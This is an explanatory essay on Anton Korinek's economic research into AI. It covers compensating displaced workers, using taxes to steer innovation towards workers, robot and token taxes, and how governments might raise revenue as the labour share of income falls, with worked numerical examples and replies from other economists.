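# Anton Korinek on taxing AI and sharing its gains

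## Who loses when machines replace workers, and can they be compensated?

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies what advanced AI may do to wages, inequality and government revenue. Most people live mainly off their pay, and governments in rich countries raise more money from taxing that pay than from any other source. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, which economists call the labour share. The other 40 per cent, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and companies. If machines took over most work, the labour share might fall a long way. The state would then have to support people who no longer earn much, while losing its main source of tax.

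Korinek's early research was on financial crises. He turned to AI in 2015, when the technology was improving fast and he had just become a father, according to a university profile, Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). His main co-authors since then include Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, and Lee Lockwood, a colleague at Virginia. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood define "transformative AI" as machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work, including physical work.

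Korinek now also leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic. This is a competing interest, because Anthropic would owe some of the taxes he analyses and benefits if the public believes that AI's gains can pay for AI's damage. In July, Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic had hired three economics professors since May, one of them from Virginia, and that some industry observers worry that corporate backing could distort research. Korinek's theory of compensation dates from 2017, but Anthropic's own institute published his 2026 estimates of how much compensation might cost, as a working paper.

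### Insurance that no one could buy

The theory starts with *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, a 2017 working paper by Korinek and Stiglitz that became a book chapter in 2019. They criticize economists for saying that technical progress can make everybody better off without explaining how. They examine when worker-replacing AI could be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off.

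Korinek and Stiglitz begin by imagining a market where people could buy insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators. Among other risks, people would insure against someone inventing a machine that does their job. When the machine arrived, the winners would be contractually obliged to pay the losers, and everyone would welcome the invention. A programme that compensates displaced workers after the fact therefore does roughly what a complete insurance market would have done. Korinek and Stiglitz sharply criticize politicians who oppose such programmes in the name of free markets, because an ideal free market would have offered the same insurance.

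Economists call the workers' loss a pecuniary externality, a gain or loss that reaches other people through changes in prices or wages. In a textbook economy with every market in place, such losses do not reduce efficiency, because one person's loss is another's gain. But when people cannot insure against these losses, they make the economy inefficient.

Nobody sells this insurance, for several reasons. Workers would have needed to buy it before anyone took AI seriously, perhaps through a contract their grandparents signed, because once the danger is real the premium is itself a heavy loss. It is also hard to write a contract about something nobody has invented yet. The natural sellers would be the future winners, who know more about what is coming than the buyers do. And innovators who had signed away all their winnings would have little reason to work hard. Taxes also weaken the incentive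 to work, though Korinek and Stiglitz think the effect is mild for the very highest earners. They doubt that Bill Gates would have acted much differently if he had been told in advance that the government would take half of his returns beyond $10 billion.

This argument depends on a contract that nobody signed. Someone who thinks we owe only what we have agreed to pay can accept the economics and still refuse the transfer, but they can't then argue that compensation interferes with an otherwise efficient market.

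Without insurance, whether everyone can gain depends on how much is lost in redistributing the gains. If a government could use lump-sum transfers, which are payments or charges that do not depend on anything a person chooses, any invention that raised output could leave everybody better off, because there would be more to divide. But real taxes change what people do. A tax on wages leads some people to work less, and economists call the resulting loss a distortion. If distortions are large, they can use up the gains before workers are fully compensated. It is then rational for workers to resist the machines, and Korinek and Stiglitz say the same of the Luddites, the English textile workers who fought automation two centuries ago.

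Where markets work badly, an invention can leave everyone poorer, and even costless transfers would not fix that. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming before the Great Depression. Better methods drove down crop prices and with them farm incomes. Many farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities, where the new jobs might have been, and they could no longer afford what the cities made, so urban workers suffered too. There is also no theorem guaranteeing that private inventors will pick the inventions that serve society best, which is one reason Korinek and Stiglitz later looked at influencing innovation directly.

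They lean towards the hopeful view that compensating workers who lose out to AI is affordable, because a government can change patent law, competition law and much else besides its tax rates. They admit they cannot rule out that it will be unaffordable.

### What one more machine does to pay

Korinek and Stiglitz trace inequality to two sources. One is the surplus that innovators earn. Patents, secrecy, rare talent or being first can let an innovator collect far more than the innovation cost. The excess is a rent, which Korinek and Lockwood define as a return above what is necessary to induce an activity. They contrast it with the normal return, which is the risk-adjusted return an investor needs in order to invest. The state can take a rent without stopping the activity, but taking part of the normal return prevents some investment. Nearly everything Korinek has written on tax relies on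 this difference.

The other source touches people who had nothing to do with the invention. Software that reads X-rays may lower the pay of radiologists and raise the pay of the people who write such software. Korinek and Stiglitz capture this in a very small model. Output is

Y = F(K, H + M)

where K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Adding H and M together means that a machine is a perfect substitute for a person. They also assume constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output. Under competition each input earns its marginal product, the amount that one more unit of it would add to output. Call the wage w and the return on a unit of capital r. A theorem of Euler's guarantees that these payments exactly exhaust output:

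Y = w(H + M) + rK

Now add one machine. Output rises by the machine's marginal product, which is w, and the machine's owner collects precisely that amount. Nothing is left over for anybody else. But labour has become a little more plentiful and capital a little scarcer, so w falls and r rises, and since the payments must still add up to output, those two changes have to cancel:

(H + M) × (change in w) + K × (change in r) = 0

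The owners of existing capital gain exactly what existing workers lose, and they did nothing to earn it. A tax that returns this money to the workers puts both groups back where they were, and the machine's own output remains as a net addition.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Korinek and Stiglitz. Suppose output is the square root of K(L + R), where K is capital, L is human labour and R is the number of robots. There is one unit of capital and one unit of labour. Without robots, output is 1, and workers and capital each get 0.5. Robots then become available at a cost of 0.4 each. A robot does the same work as a person who earns 0.5, so firms buy robots until one more would add only 0.4 to output, which happens at R = 0.5625. Output is now 1.25, of which 0.225 pays for the robots.

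| | Before robots | With robots | After a transfer of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Capital income | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.525 |
| Output net of robot costs | 1 | 1.025 | 1.025 |

Workers lose 0.1 and owners of capital gain 0.125, so a transfer of 0.1 fully compensates the workers and still leaves the owners 0.025 ahead. That surplus comes from the earlier robots, the first of which adds almost 0.5 to output but costs only 0.4.

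The example also shows that it is harder to compensate workers when robots are costly than when they are cheap. If a robot costs 0.4, making workers whole takes 80 per cent of capital's gain. If it costs 0.25, the wage falls to 0.25 and capital income rises to 1, so the transfer takes half of capital's gain. At a cost of 0.1, workers would be nearly destitute without help, but a fifth of capital's gain would make up their loss. The exact fractions depend on the square root, but the intuition is more general, since a machine only slightly cheaper than a person pushes wages down without creating much to share.

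Korinek and Stiglitz qualify the claim that such a tax is costless. It holds for capital installed before the windfall, because a tax can't discourage investment that has already been made. But a tax on new capital can discourage investment, and tax authorities may struggle to tell the two kinds of capital apart. This difficulty seems greater in 2026 than they suggested in 2017. Companies now build data centres because they expect AI to be profitable, so much of what those centres earn is the return that motivated building them, and taxing it would discourage companies from building more.

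### When capital catches up, and land does not

The example holds capital fixed, which is reasonable for a year or two. Over a longer period, the higher return on capital leads people to build more of it. In the simplest version of the model, capital grows in step with the combined labour of humans and machines, and the wage returns to its original level. Workers' share of income falls towards zero because machines do a growing part of the work, but workers are no poorer in absolute terms. The transition can still be hard on them. Korinek and Stiglitz cite simulations by Andrew Berg and colleagues in which capital takes decades to catch up.

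Korinek's later work is less comforting. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages can rise as long as enough hard tasks remain for people, but they fall if automation outpaces the supply of capital, and they collapse once machines can do everything.

Land makes matters worse because its supply is fixed. As machine labour multiplies, more production competes for the same land. Land prices rise, real wages fall, and in the long run the gains from progress go to the owners of land and other inputs whose supply cannot grow. Workers can lose even if their wages buy as many manufactured goods as before, because housing costs more. Korinek and Stiglitz picture rich owners taking the centre of a city while workers commute from its edge.

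Yet workers are also easiest to compensate in this case, at least in principle. A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land, so the state can tax the gains and pass them to workers without distorting the economy.

What if a government can neither tax land properly nor make lump-sum transfers? Korinek and Stiglitz then combine two cruder instruments, the length of patents and a tax on capital. Longer patents encourage innovators to build more worker-replacing machines, which lowers the wage. The capital tax raises money for workers, whose income becomes

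I = w + τK(τ)

where τ is the tax rate and K(τ) is the capital that people still supply at that rate. Starting from no patent protection, the government can lengthen patents a little and raise τ until I is back at its old level. This works only if the supply of capital is not too sensitive to the tax. If investors pull back sharply, the government loses revenue, and wages drop further because each worker has less capital to work with.

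Shortening patents is also a kind of transfer. When a patent expires, rivals copy the invention, prices fall and workers gain as consumers, though shorter patents also slow innovation. Korinek and Stiglitz find that the mix of patent length and tax that is best for workers over time generally still produces positive growth. Workers with a say over both policies would tax the machines' owners and allow automation.

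Korinek and Stiglitz set aside whether workers would have that say. In a footnote, they call the politics perhaps even harder than the economics and beyond their scope. They do note that innovators as a group have reason to support redistribution, since angry majorities can block innovation, but that each innovator alone does better by avoiding tax and lobbying for exemptions. Their theory therefore shows that the money for compensation can exist under fairly broad conditions, but gives no reason to expect that it will be paid.

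### How large the bill might be

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, quantify the problem for the United States in 2030. Their model divides workers into two groups. Managers, professionals, and sales and office staff work in cognitive occupations, which AI can partly take over. AI does not directly affect everyone else, such as electricians and construction workers. They present three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 30 per cent of all tasks by 2030, more than doubles productivity on those tasks, does nine-tenths of them without a person, and creates no new tasks for people.

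GDP in that scenario is 32.4 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, but the labour share falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent. Workers' total income is therefore almost unchanged, at 59.8 per cent of what GDP would have been without AI (0.452 × 1.324) instead of 60 per cent. Capital income rises by 81 per cent and accounts for practically the entire gain.

Although the total breaks even, cognitive workers lose heavily while other workers gain. Cognitive wages end up 11.5 per cent below their no-AI path, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 per cent, and 17.9 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Wages in all other occupations are 33.6 per cent higher. Restoring the cognitive occupations' lost pay would take a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. The country could afford it, because the economy's gain is nearly three times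 the cognitive workers' loss, and everyone else would still be more than 20 per cent ahead. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that policymakers "should get ready to spend." Korinek and colleagues are more guarded. They write that transfers on that scale in response to technological change have no precedent, and that compensation mostly did not happen on its own after Chinese imports hit parts of the American economy.

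Slower growth can make it harder to compensate workers. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI spreads widely and replaces people but improves the work only moderately, and in which capital expands slowly. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, and fully compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84 per cent of that gain.

The wage results depend a good deal on how readily the supply of capital expands, which they assume and have not measured. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 per cent above its no-AI path under their central assumption, 9.2 per cent below it if capital responds sluggishly, and 30 per cent above it if capital responds without limit. The model also omits land, and with it the force that hurts workers most in the 2017 theory.

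The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the problem looks smaller once one accounts for growth. His calculation in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) covers ten years and assumes that, without AI, the economy would grow 2 per cent a year and labour's share of income would be 60 per cent. If AI raises growth to 5 per cent a year, that share can fall to about 45 per cent before workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI. At 10 per cent growth, it can fall to 28 per cent. In a techno-optimist's scenario, with 10 per cent growth and a labour share of 22.9 per cent, a transfer of 5.3 per cent of GDP would make up workers' loss. A pessimist's scenario, with 2.1 per cent growth and a labour share of 56.6 per cent, would require a transfer of 2.7 per cent.

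Compensating workers appears to cost less in the pessimist's case, but AI also brings far less extra income to capital. On Tabarrok's figures, compensation would take over 70 per cent of that extra income, against less than 10 per cent in the techno-optimist's case. His argument therefore depends on fast growth, and anyone who doubts that growth has more reason to worry about compensation.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, then took up the 9 per cent figure and called the outlook behind it too pessimistic. He points out that much adjustment happens without anyone changing jobs, as when an accountant retires and a young person who might have replaced her trains as a nurse. He adds that governments can compensate workers by moving taxes from labour to consumption, because owners of capital consume too. With a labour share of 45 per cent, each dollar moved this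 way cuts labour's burden by 55 cents, so a shift worth 5 per cent of GDP gives workers relief worth 2.75 per cent of GDP without raising total tax. He also disputes that large transfers are so unfamiliar, since American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020 and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 per cent of GDP after abolition.

The point about retirement is sound over ten years, but Tabarrok grants that retirement does little by 2030, when the 9 per cent bill would already be due. Both of his precedents are smaller than that bill, and neither was a lasting programme for workers displaced by machines. In the British case, the money went to people with property and influence.

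A different weakness of the tax shift is that it helps people in proportion to the labour tax they pay. In the extreme scenario, the largest relief per head would tend to go to people still in work, including the electrician whose wage has just risen by a third. The accountant without a job pays no tax on wages, so she would get no relief, and she would pay more tax on her groceries. Tabarrok accepts that unemployed workers would still need payments and that preserving total labour income does not protect every worker.

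Even the 9 per cent figure is an average over a very large group. In Korinek and colleagues' model, all cognitive workers earn the same wage, and those who change occupation immediately get the going rate in the new one, with no pay cut for lost experience. In studies they cite, displaced workers who find new jobs take pay cuts of 10 to 20 per cent, and the losses are concentrated among those who change occupation. A government could therefore pay out the full 9 per cent, restore the group's total pay, and still leave many people in it worse off than before.

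## When should a tax steer innovation towards workers?

Compensation reaches workers only after they have lost pay, and a government may struggle to raise the money or identify who should receive it. It could act earlier by steering innovation, which means influencing what technologies companies develop. It can do this through taxes, subsidies, research grants, or rules that give workers a say in what their employers buy. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) started from the premise that the economy should offer well-paid jobs to everyone able to work. They argued that very large transfers are hard to sustain politically, and that jobs give people identity and meaning as well as income. They have since revised the paper several times, and the latest versions describe a point beyond which steering loses its value.

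### Giving up output on purpose

The fullest derivation is in Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 draft. They first show that if a government can move money between people at no cost, it should choose the technology that yields the most output and then share the proceeds. Economists call this production efficiency, and it bears on Korinek and Lockwood's later advice against taxing robots and compute. Competitive firms already choose the technology that maximises output, so such a government has no reason to steer innovation.

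Korinek and Stiglitz then suppose that the government cannot make transfers at all. People live on what their labour and property earn, so the government can help poor people only by favouring technologies that raise the value of what they own, which for most of them is their labour. That can justify accepting lower output. Real governments are in between, since they can redistribute, but only at some loss. In Korinek and Stiglitz's May 2025 version, the government weighs the output it gives up by steering technology against the cost of taxing and transferring money instead.

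For the case without transfers, the best tax on a technology A is

τ = −Σₕ (∂wₕ/∂A) × Cov(u′, ℓₕ)

The sum runs over the factors of production h, such as capital and each kind of labour. The first term is the technology's effect on that factor's pay. In the second term, ℓₕ is how much of the factor a person owns, and u′ is marginal utility, the value of one more dollar to that person. The covariance of ℓₕ and u′ is positive when the people who own a lot of the factor also most need the money. So a technology is taxed if it lowers the pay of unskilled labour and subsidised if it raises that pay.

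A firm that faces a tax of τ per unit uses the technology until one more unit adds exactly τ to output. Under constant returns, that extra output equals the sum of the changes in everyone's income. The government wants the firm to stop where those changes, each weighted by what a dollar is worth to the person concerned, add up to zero. Subtracting one condition from the other gives the formula.

Suppose a technology costs a worker $1 and brings an owner of capital $1.50, and that an extra dollar is worth 1.2 to the worker and 0.8 to the owner. Output rises by 50 cents, but the worker's weighted loss and the owner's weighted gain are both 1.2, so the government should go no further. The covariance is 0.1 for labour and −0.1 for capital. The formula gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5, or 25 cents per person, which is 50 cents for two people and just enough to stop the firm at that point.

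### What a robot tax costs

In the earlier example, robots cost 0.4 each and push the wage down from 0.5 to 0.4. If the government charges 0.05 per robot and gives the revenue to workers, each robot costs firms 0.45 in all. Firms then stop buying robots once another would add less than that, and the wage also settles at 0.45.

| | No tax | Tax of 0.05 | Tax of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in use | 0.563 | 0.235 | 0 |
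| Wage | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Revenue paid to workers | 0 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Capital income | 0.625 | 0.556 | 0.5 |
| Total income (rounded) | 1.025 | 1.017 | 1 |

With the tax at 0.05, workers gain 0.062 and owners lose 0.069, so workers receive 89 cents for every dollar that owners give up. Most of the workers' gain comes from higher wages, and very little comes from the tax revenue. If the tax doubles to 0.1, workers gain another 0.038 and owners lose another 0.056, so workers receive only 69 cents for each additional dollar that owners give up. At that rate firms buy no robots, and the economy loses everything that robots had added.

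A small tax wastes almost nothing because it deters only robots that were barely profitable. Each further increase deters robots that produce more than they cost. Once the tax reaches 0.05, another small increase wastes about 22 cents of each dollar it takes from owners. A government whose ordinary taxes and benefits waste less than that should tax robots more lightly and redistribute instead, while one whose system wastes more should tax robots more. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) reach the same general conclusion in *Steering Technological Progress*: steering does more good when the safety net is less efficient. A transfer that wasted nothing would be better than any robot tax, since it could give workers their old 0.5 and leave owners with 0.525.

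### Which inventions raise pay

Robots in this example do exactly what workers do, but most inventions affect wages less directly. Korinek and Stiglitz think it is more realistic to treat capital and labour as gross complements, which means firms cannot easily replace one with the other. In that case, better machines make workers relatively scarce, which raises wages.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other, is one half, and wages and capital income both start at 0.25. Doubling the productivity of capital raises the wage to 0.44 and lowers capital income to 0.22. Doubling the productivity of labour instead raises capital income to 0.44 and lowers the wage to 0.22, even though total output rises by a third.

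A government that wants higher wages should therefore favour better machines over tools that make each worker more productive, as long as the machines don't take over the workers' tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Korinek and Stiglitz's favourite example of a worker-friendly invention, the intelligent assistant, which they class as a technology that makes labour more productive. If an assistant lets one person in a call centre do the work of two, call-centre workers as a group gain only if demand for their work grows enough to offset the drop in workers needed per call. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in their 2021 draft that the benefit to workers depends on this growth in demand.

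The draft also covers how much to automate. In its model, the share of tasks that machines do equals capital's share of income. If capital and labour are equally plentiful, output is highest when machines do half the tasks. Cutting the machines' share to 40 per cent would reduce output by only 2 per cent but raise workers' income by about 18 per cent, at the expense of capital owners. A government could lower the share by limiting automation or by encouraging new tasks for people.

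Inventions change prices as well as pay. The 2025 version adds a term to the tax formula for what each person buys, which favours innovation in goods that take up a large part of poor people's budgets. The effects on prices and pay can conflict. When food gets cheaper, people don't eat much more of it, so better farming helps poor shoppers but reduces demand for farm workers. Whether to subsidise or tax such an invention could depend on which group is larger and poorer.

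In one application, steering need not reduce output. Specialised workers are more productive, but they are harder to replace and can bargain for higher pay. Korinek and Stiglitz show that firms may therefore choose a less productive method that makes workers interchangeable, and they suggest the conveyor belt and fast-food procedures as possible examples. In this case, a government that cares enough about workers would push firms towards the more productive method.

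### When labour is worth little

The later versions mainly add an analysis of what happens as technology erodes the value of labour. According to Korinek and Stiglitz's 2026 abstract, the benefits of steering grow at first, because workers need the help more, but decline past a critical threshold, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. The intuition is that steering works by changing what labour earns, so it does little for people whose work is worth almost nothing, even if an invention doubles that value.

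In the robot economy, for example, if robots cost 0.1 instead of 0.4, the wage without any policy is 0.1. A tax high enough to end robot use would raise the wage by 0.4, back to 0.5, but would reduce the economy's income by 1.6. A tax of just 0.1 per robot would leave the wage at 0.2 and raise 0.525 in revenue. With that revenue handed out to them, workers would have 0.725 in all, well above the 0.5 they earned before there were robots. When robots are this cheap, the tax helps workers mainly by raising money to hand out.

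Korinek and Stiglitz also expect the aim of steering to shift from pay towards the quality of work as people get more income from other sources. An extra dollar of pay then matters less to them, and it matters more whether their work is pleasant, sociable or meaningful. In the 2021 draft, firms ignore these qualities completely, which follows from the assumption that people supply the same amount of labour whatever the job is like. In practice people leave bad jobs or ask for more pay to do them, so employers have some reason to care, though perhaps too little.

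Korinek writes in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* that steering now would buy time to build institutions for an economy that needs little human work, such as a universal income that grows with non-labour income, or public stakes in AI companies. Eventually, he writes, it would be best to phase out work gradually. He does not estimate where the threshold lies, so a government would have to judge when to change course. Buying time also carries a political risk, because voters whose wages are holding up may see little need for the new institutions.

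### Can anyone pick the right inventions?

The tax formula requires someone to know how a technology will affect wages, preferably before it spreads. Korinek and Stiglitz's examples show how hard this is. In April 2020 they listed Uber and Lyft among the technologies that increase demand for labour, but in their August draft they cited ride-sharing as a case where technology seemed to have lowered the returns to labour.

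An official deciding whether to tax or subsidise ride-sharing would have had to choose between more jobs and better-paid ones, and between the interests of existing drivers and those of new ones. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) count about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018. Over the same years, drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average.

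Intelligent assistants raise the same problem. Korinek and Stiglitz praise augmented-reality devices that guide less-skilled workers through complicated jobs step by step, though they warn in a footnote that such devices may turn people into "robots" who merely follow instructions. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a similar tool for aircraft maintenance, with cameras and sensors on a hard hat, and use it as their example of technology that hurts workers. Airlines would have no reason to pay a trained mechanic's wage if untrained people could do the job by following the prompts.

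Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types and find that only one, technology that creates new tasks requiring new expertise, is unambiguously good for workers. It is hard to tell whether a particular product belongs to that type. They compare an AI assistant that helps custodial workers with disabilities plan their tasks with the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little in technology and that the difference lies in the employer's intention, in which case a tax on the technology would fall on both.

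Korinek and Stiglitz accept that their policies will be harder to apply to more fundamental innovations. They suggest that innovators may know more than officials, and that governments could commit in advance to tax or subsidise an innovation once its effects are clear. Companies would then have to forecast those effects instead of officials. The commitment would steer innovation only if companies believed that a future government would keep it.

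Acemoglu and colleagues agree that it is hard to target worker-friendly technology "in the abstract", and suggest starting with health care and education. American government insurance programmes pay for 43 per cent of health spending, so the state could, for example, set reimbursement rules that favour nurse practitioners who use AI to do more advanced work. Unlike a tax on an AI tool, a buyer's terms can depend on how a hospital uses it. Acemoglu and colleagues make a weaker case that markets neglect such tools. They offer reasons why firms might prefer automation, including a wish to weaken workers' bargaining power, but call their assessment informal. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) estimates that markets may substantially distort the direction of industrial automation, but describes the evidence as suggestive.

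Governments could also stop the tax system from favouring machines, without having to forecast particular inventions. Korinek and Stiglitz would reduce taxes on labour, and Acemoglu and colleagues would equalise the marginal taxes on hiring people and buying equipment or software. The economist Raghuram Rajan, in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), proposes a low, gradually rising tax on the tokens American firms use, because these firms pay social security contributions for workers but not for AI. Tokens are the units of text that AI models process and generate. The aim is to remove an existing bias against workers, so a government could support it without giving workers any special weight.

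### Other reasons to tax automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that a government should tax automation even if it cares only about profits. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them with AI reduces its rivals' sales as well as its own. Suppose that workers spend half their income on a sector's products, those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their pay, and seven equal firms share the market. Each dollar a firm cuts from wages then reduces the sector's sales by 35 cents. The firm loses 5 cents of that and its rivals lose 30.

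Each firm ignores the sales its rivals lose when it automates, so it automates too much. The remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the sector's lost sales multiplied by (1 − 1/N), where N is the number of firms. Here the tax comes to 30 per cent of the wage. A monopolist would owe nothing, since it already bears the whole loss. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, the tax would become a subsidy.

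A universal basic income does not solve the problem in this model, because it adds the same amount to sales no matter how much a firm automates. A proportional tax on profits does not solve it either, because it reduces the profit from every choice by the same percentage, so the most profitable choice stays the same.

The model's weak point is its measure of the loss. In the basic version, firms produce just as much after automating as before, and sales fall only because prices do. Buyers gain from the lower prices, but the model counts only money incomes and so omits that gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, when they consider more productive AI, that their measure understates what consumers gain. They also initially assume that owners spend none of their profits in the sector, and the problem shrinks when they relax that assumption. The argument is more convincing for a slump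 in which displaced workers cut their spending and nobody else makes up for it than as a general reason to tax automation.

Two earlier papers on robot taxes are closer to Korinek and Stiglitz. Costinot and Werning justify a tax by its effect on the distribution of income. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles focus on the transition, when older workers are stuck in occupations that robots are taking over. In their model, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report, the best robot tax falls to zero as those workers retire and younger ones choose their occupations knowing what robots can do.

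That is a good argument for a temporary tax as long as young people can move into better occupations. It would not apply to transformative AI, which could take over any occupation they chose. A robot tax might then have to last much longer, but by Korinek and Stiglitz's reasoning its purpose would be to raise revenue, because there would be little wage income left to protect.

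## What should governments tax if wages shrink?

Governments need revenue to compensate workers, and most of it now comes from wages. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) trace about three-quarters of American federal revenue to labour. Payroll taxes supply 36 per cent of the total and the individual income tax supplies 49 per cent, with only about a fifth of that income tax coming from business and investment income.

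In their technical primer, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In Stage 1, labour matters little for production, but people are still the consumers. In Stage 2, AI systems also consume much of what the economy produces, so governments would need different taxes.

They start with the advice that most tax economists would give today. Governments should raise most of their money from earnings taxes and broad consumption taxes, and set the rates by weighing the benefits of redistribution against the work that taxes discourage. Most goods should be taxed equally. Governments should also tax pollution and similar harms, along with rents from fixed factors such as unimproved land, though these taxes raise limited sums. They should leave the normal return to capital untaxed to avoid discouraging saving. Most of this advice depends on wages being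 the largest source of income.

### How much a tax on wages can raise

Let α be the capital share, so that workers receive 1 − α of output. Let ε be the elasticity of labour supply, which measures how strongly people respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10 per cent cut in take-home pay leads people to work about 5 per cent less. A tax at rate τ then shrinks hours in proportion to (1 − τ)^ε. Output shrinks by less, in proportion to (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)), because labour is only one of the inputs. The government collects τ(1 − α) of that output, and the most it can collect, as a share of output, is

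(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, the limit falls almost as fast as the labour share.

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 45% | 82% | 37% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% (rounded up) |

American taxes total about 25 per cent of GDP. If the labour share fell below about 29 per cent, no tax on wages could raise that much. A sensible government would set the rate well below the one that raises the most revenue. At today's labour share, that rate is 77 per cent, and it would leave output about 36 per cent lower than with no tax on wages, even if the capital stock stayed the same.

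However, a smaller share of a larger economy can be the same amount of money. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, a 30 per cent tax on wages raises 13.6 per cent of GDP instead of 18 per cent, but it brings in almost the same sum because workers' total pay is nearly unchanged. ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, similarly calculates that the labour share would have to drop from 57 to about 52 per cent in a single year to push tax revenue below the previous year's level, and that growth would make up the loss a year later. In modelling by Yale's Budget Lab, reported by Axios, AI improves the American fiscal outlook even with major job losses, though by less than without them.

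But the same sum may not be enough. In the extreme scenario, the state would have to pay more for road crews and care assistants and support many more unemployed people. Korinek and Lockwood add that people tend to judge inequality in relative terms, so a government might want to share out the gains from capital even if its revenue from wages held steady.

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood mainly recommend relying on consumption taxes in Stage 1. They show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. Take someone who has saved $100 and will earn another $100. With a 25 per cent tax on purchases, the $200 buys goods worth $160 before tax. A 20 per cent tax on both the savings and the earnings would also leave $160 to spend. In general, a consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on both wages and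 existing wealth.

A consumption tax discourages work as much as the equivalent wage tax, but it also acts as a levy on wealth, which still raises money after wages have shrunk. Korinek and Lockwood don't recommend imposing that levy directly, because owners would call it expropriation and the government would struggle to convince them it wouldn't do it again. They admit in a footnote that an unexpected rise in the consumption tax is an implicit levy on wealth. It would also tax retired people who had already paid income tax on the wages they saved.

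In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government returns consumption tax revenue as an equal payment to everyone. This makes the system as a whole progressive, although consumption taxes have a reputation for hurting poorer people most because they spend a larger share of their income. A government could also tax each person's income minus net saving, at rates that rise with the amount.

A tax on the normal return to capital takes a larger share of savings the longer people hold them. In *The Case for a Progressive Tax* (2011), Diamond and Saez give the example of savings that earn 5 per cent a year, with the state taking 30 per cent of that return. The saver loses 13.4 per cent of what the money could have bought after ten years and 43.8 per cent after forty. With a constant 25 per cent consumption tax, the loss is 20 per cent in both cases.

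Korinek and Lockwood use this difference to prove that a government can improve on any tax on the normal return. It abolishes the tax, raises the consumption tax to recover the revenue, and adjusts the wage tax so that work pays as well as before. Everyone can still afford what they used to buy, and savers also get the full return, so the reform is a Pareto improvement.

The proof requires three assumptions, which Korinek and Lockwood set out in an appendix. Rich and poor people must respond in the same proportion to a change in the return on savings. Each person's earning power must stay the same over time. And nobody's borrowing can be limited, since a person with no savings who cannot borrow gains nothing from an untaxed return but still pays the higher consumption tax. None of these assumptions holds in real economies, so some people would probably lose from the reform unless the government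 compensated them separately.

The tax rate must also stay constant, which seems unlikely in Stage 1. A government following this advice would keep raising its consumption tax as wages shrank, and people who expected this would have less reason to save. If everyone expected the rate to climb from 25 to 50 per cent over ten years, the purchasing power of savings earning 5 per cent a year would grow by only about 3.1 per cent a year, as if the state taxed the return at 38 per cent. A government could avoid this by raising the rate early and all at once, but a rise of that kind would look the most like expropriation.

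### Is it so wrong to tax capital income?

Diamond and Saez recommend taxing capital income substantially, for four reasons. If governments tax it lightly, people disguise their earnings as capital income. People with high earning power tend to save more, so a tax on savings helps reach them. Taxing capital lets a government lower taxes on people who cannot borrow. And it leaves people with smaller savings, which gives them more reason to keep working later in life.

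Most of these reasons should weaken as wages shrink, because there will be less pay to disguise and less work to encourage. But the reason about borrowing would still apply to people who own nothing and live on payments from the state.

Korinek and Lockwood also cite a 1971 theorem on production efficiency by Diamond and James Mirrlees to support their position. Diamond and Saez reply that the theorem does not directly apply to taxes on households' capital income. Such a tax may reduce saving, but firms can still make the most of the capital available.

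Korinek and Lockwood adapted their proof from 1980s work by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, who concluded that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. Straub and Werning (2020) proved in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* that this conclusion does not follow from Chamley's and Judd's own models. In Judd's main model, workers spend everything they receive and capitalists do all the saving. If capitalists are reluctant to shift spending between years, the prospect of a higher tax makes them save more now to protect their later spending. The extra capital raises wages and tax revenue, so a government that favours workers should keep raising the tax. If capitalists are more flexible, the best tax falls to zero, but this may take centuries.

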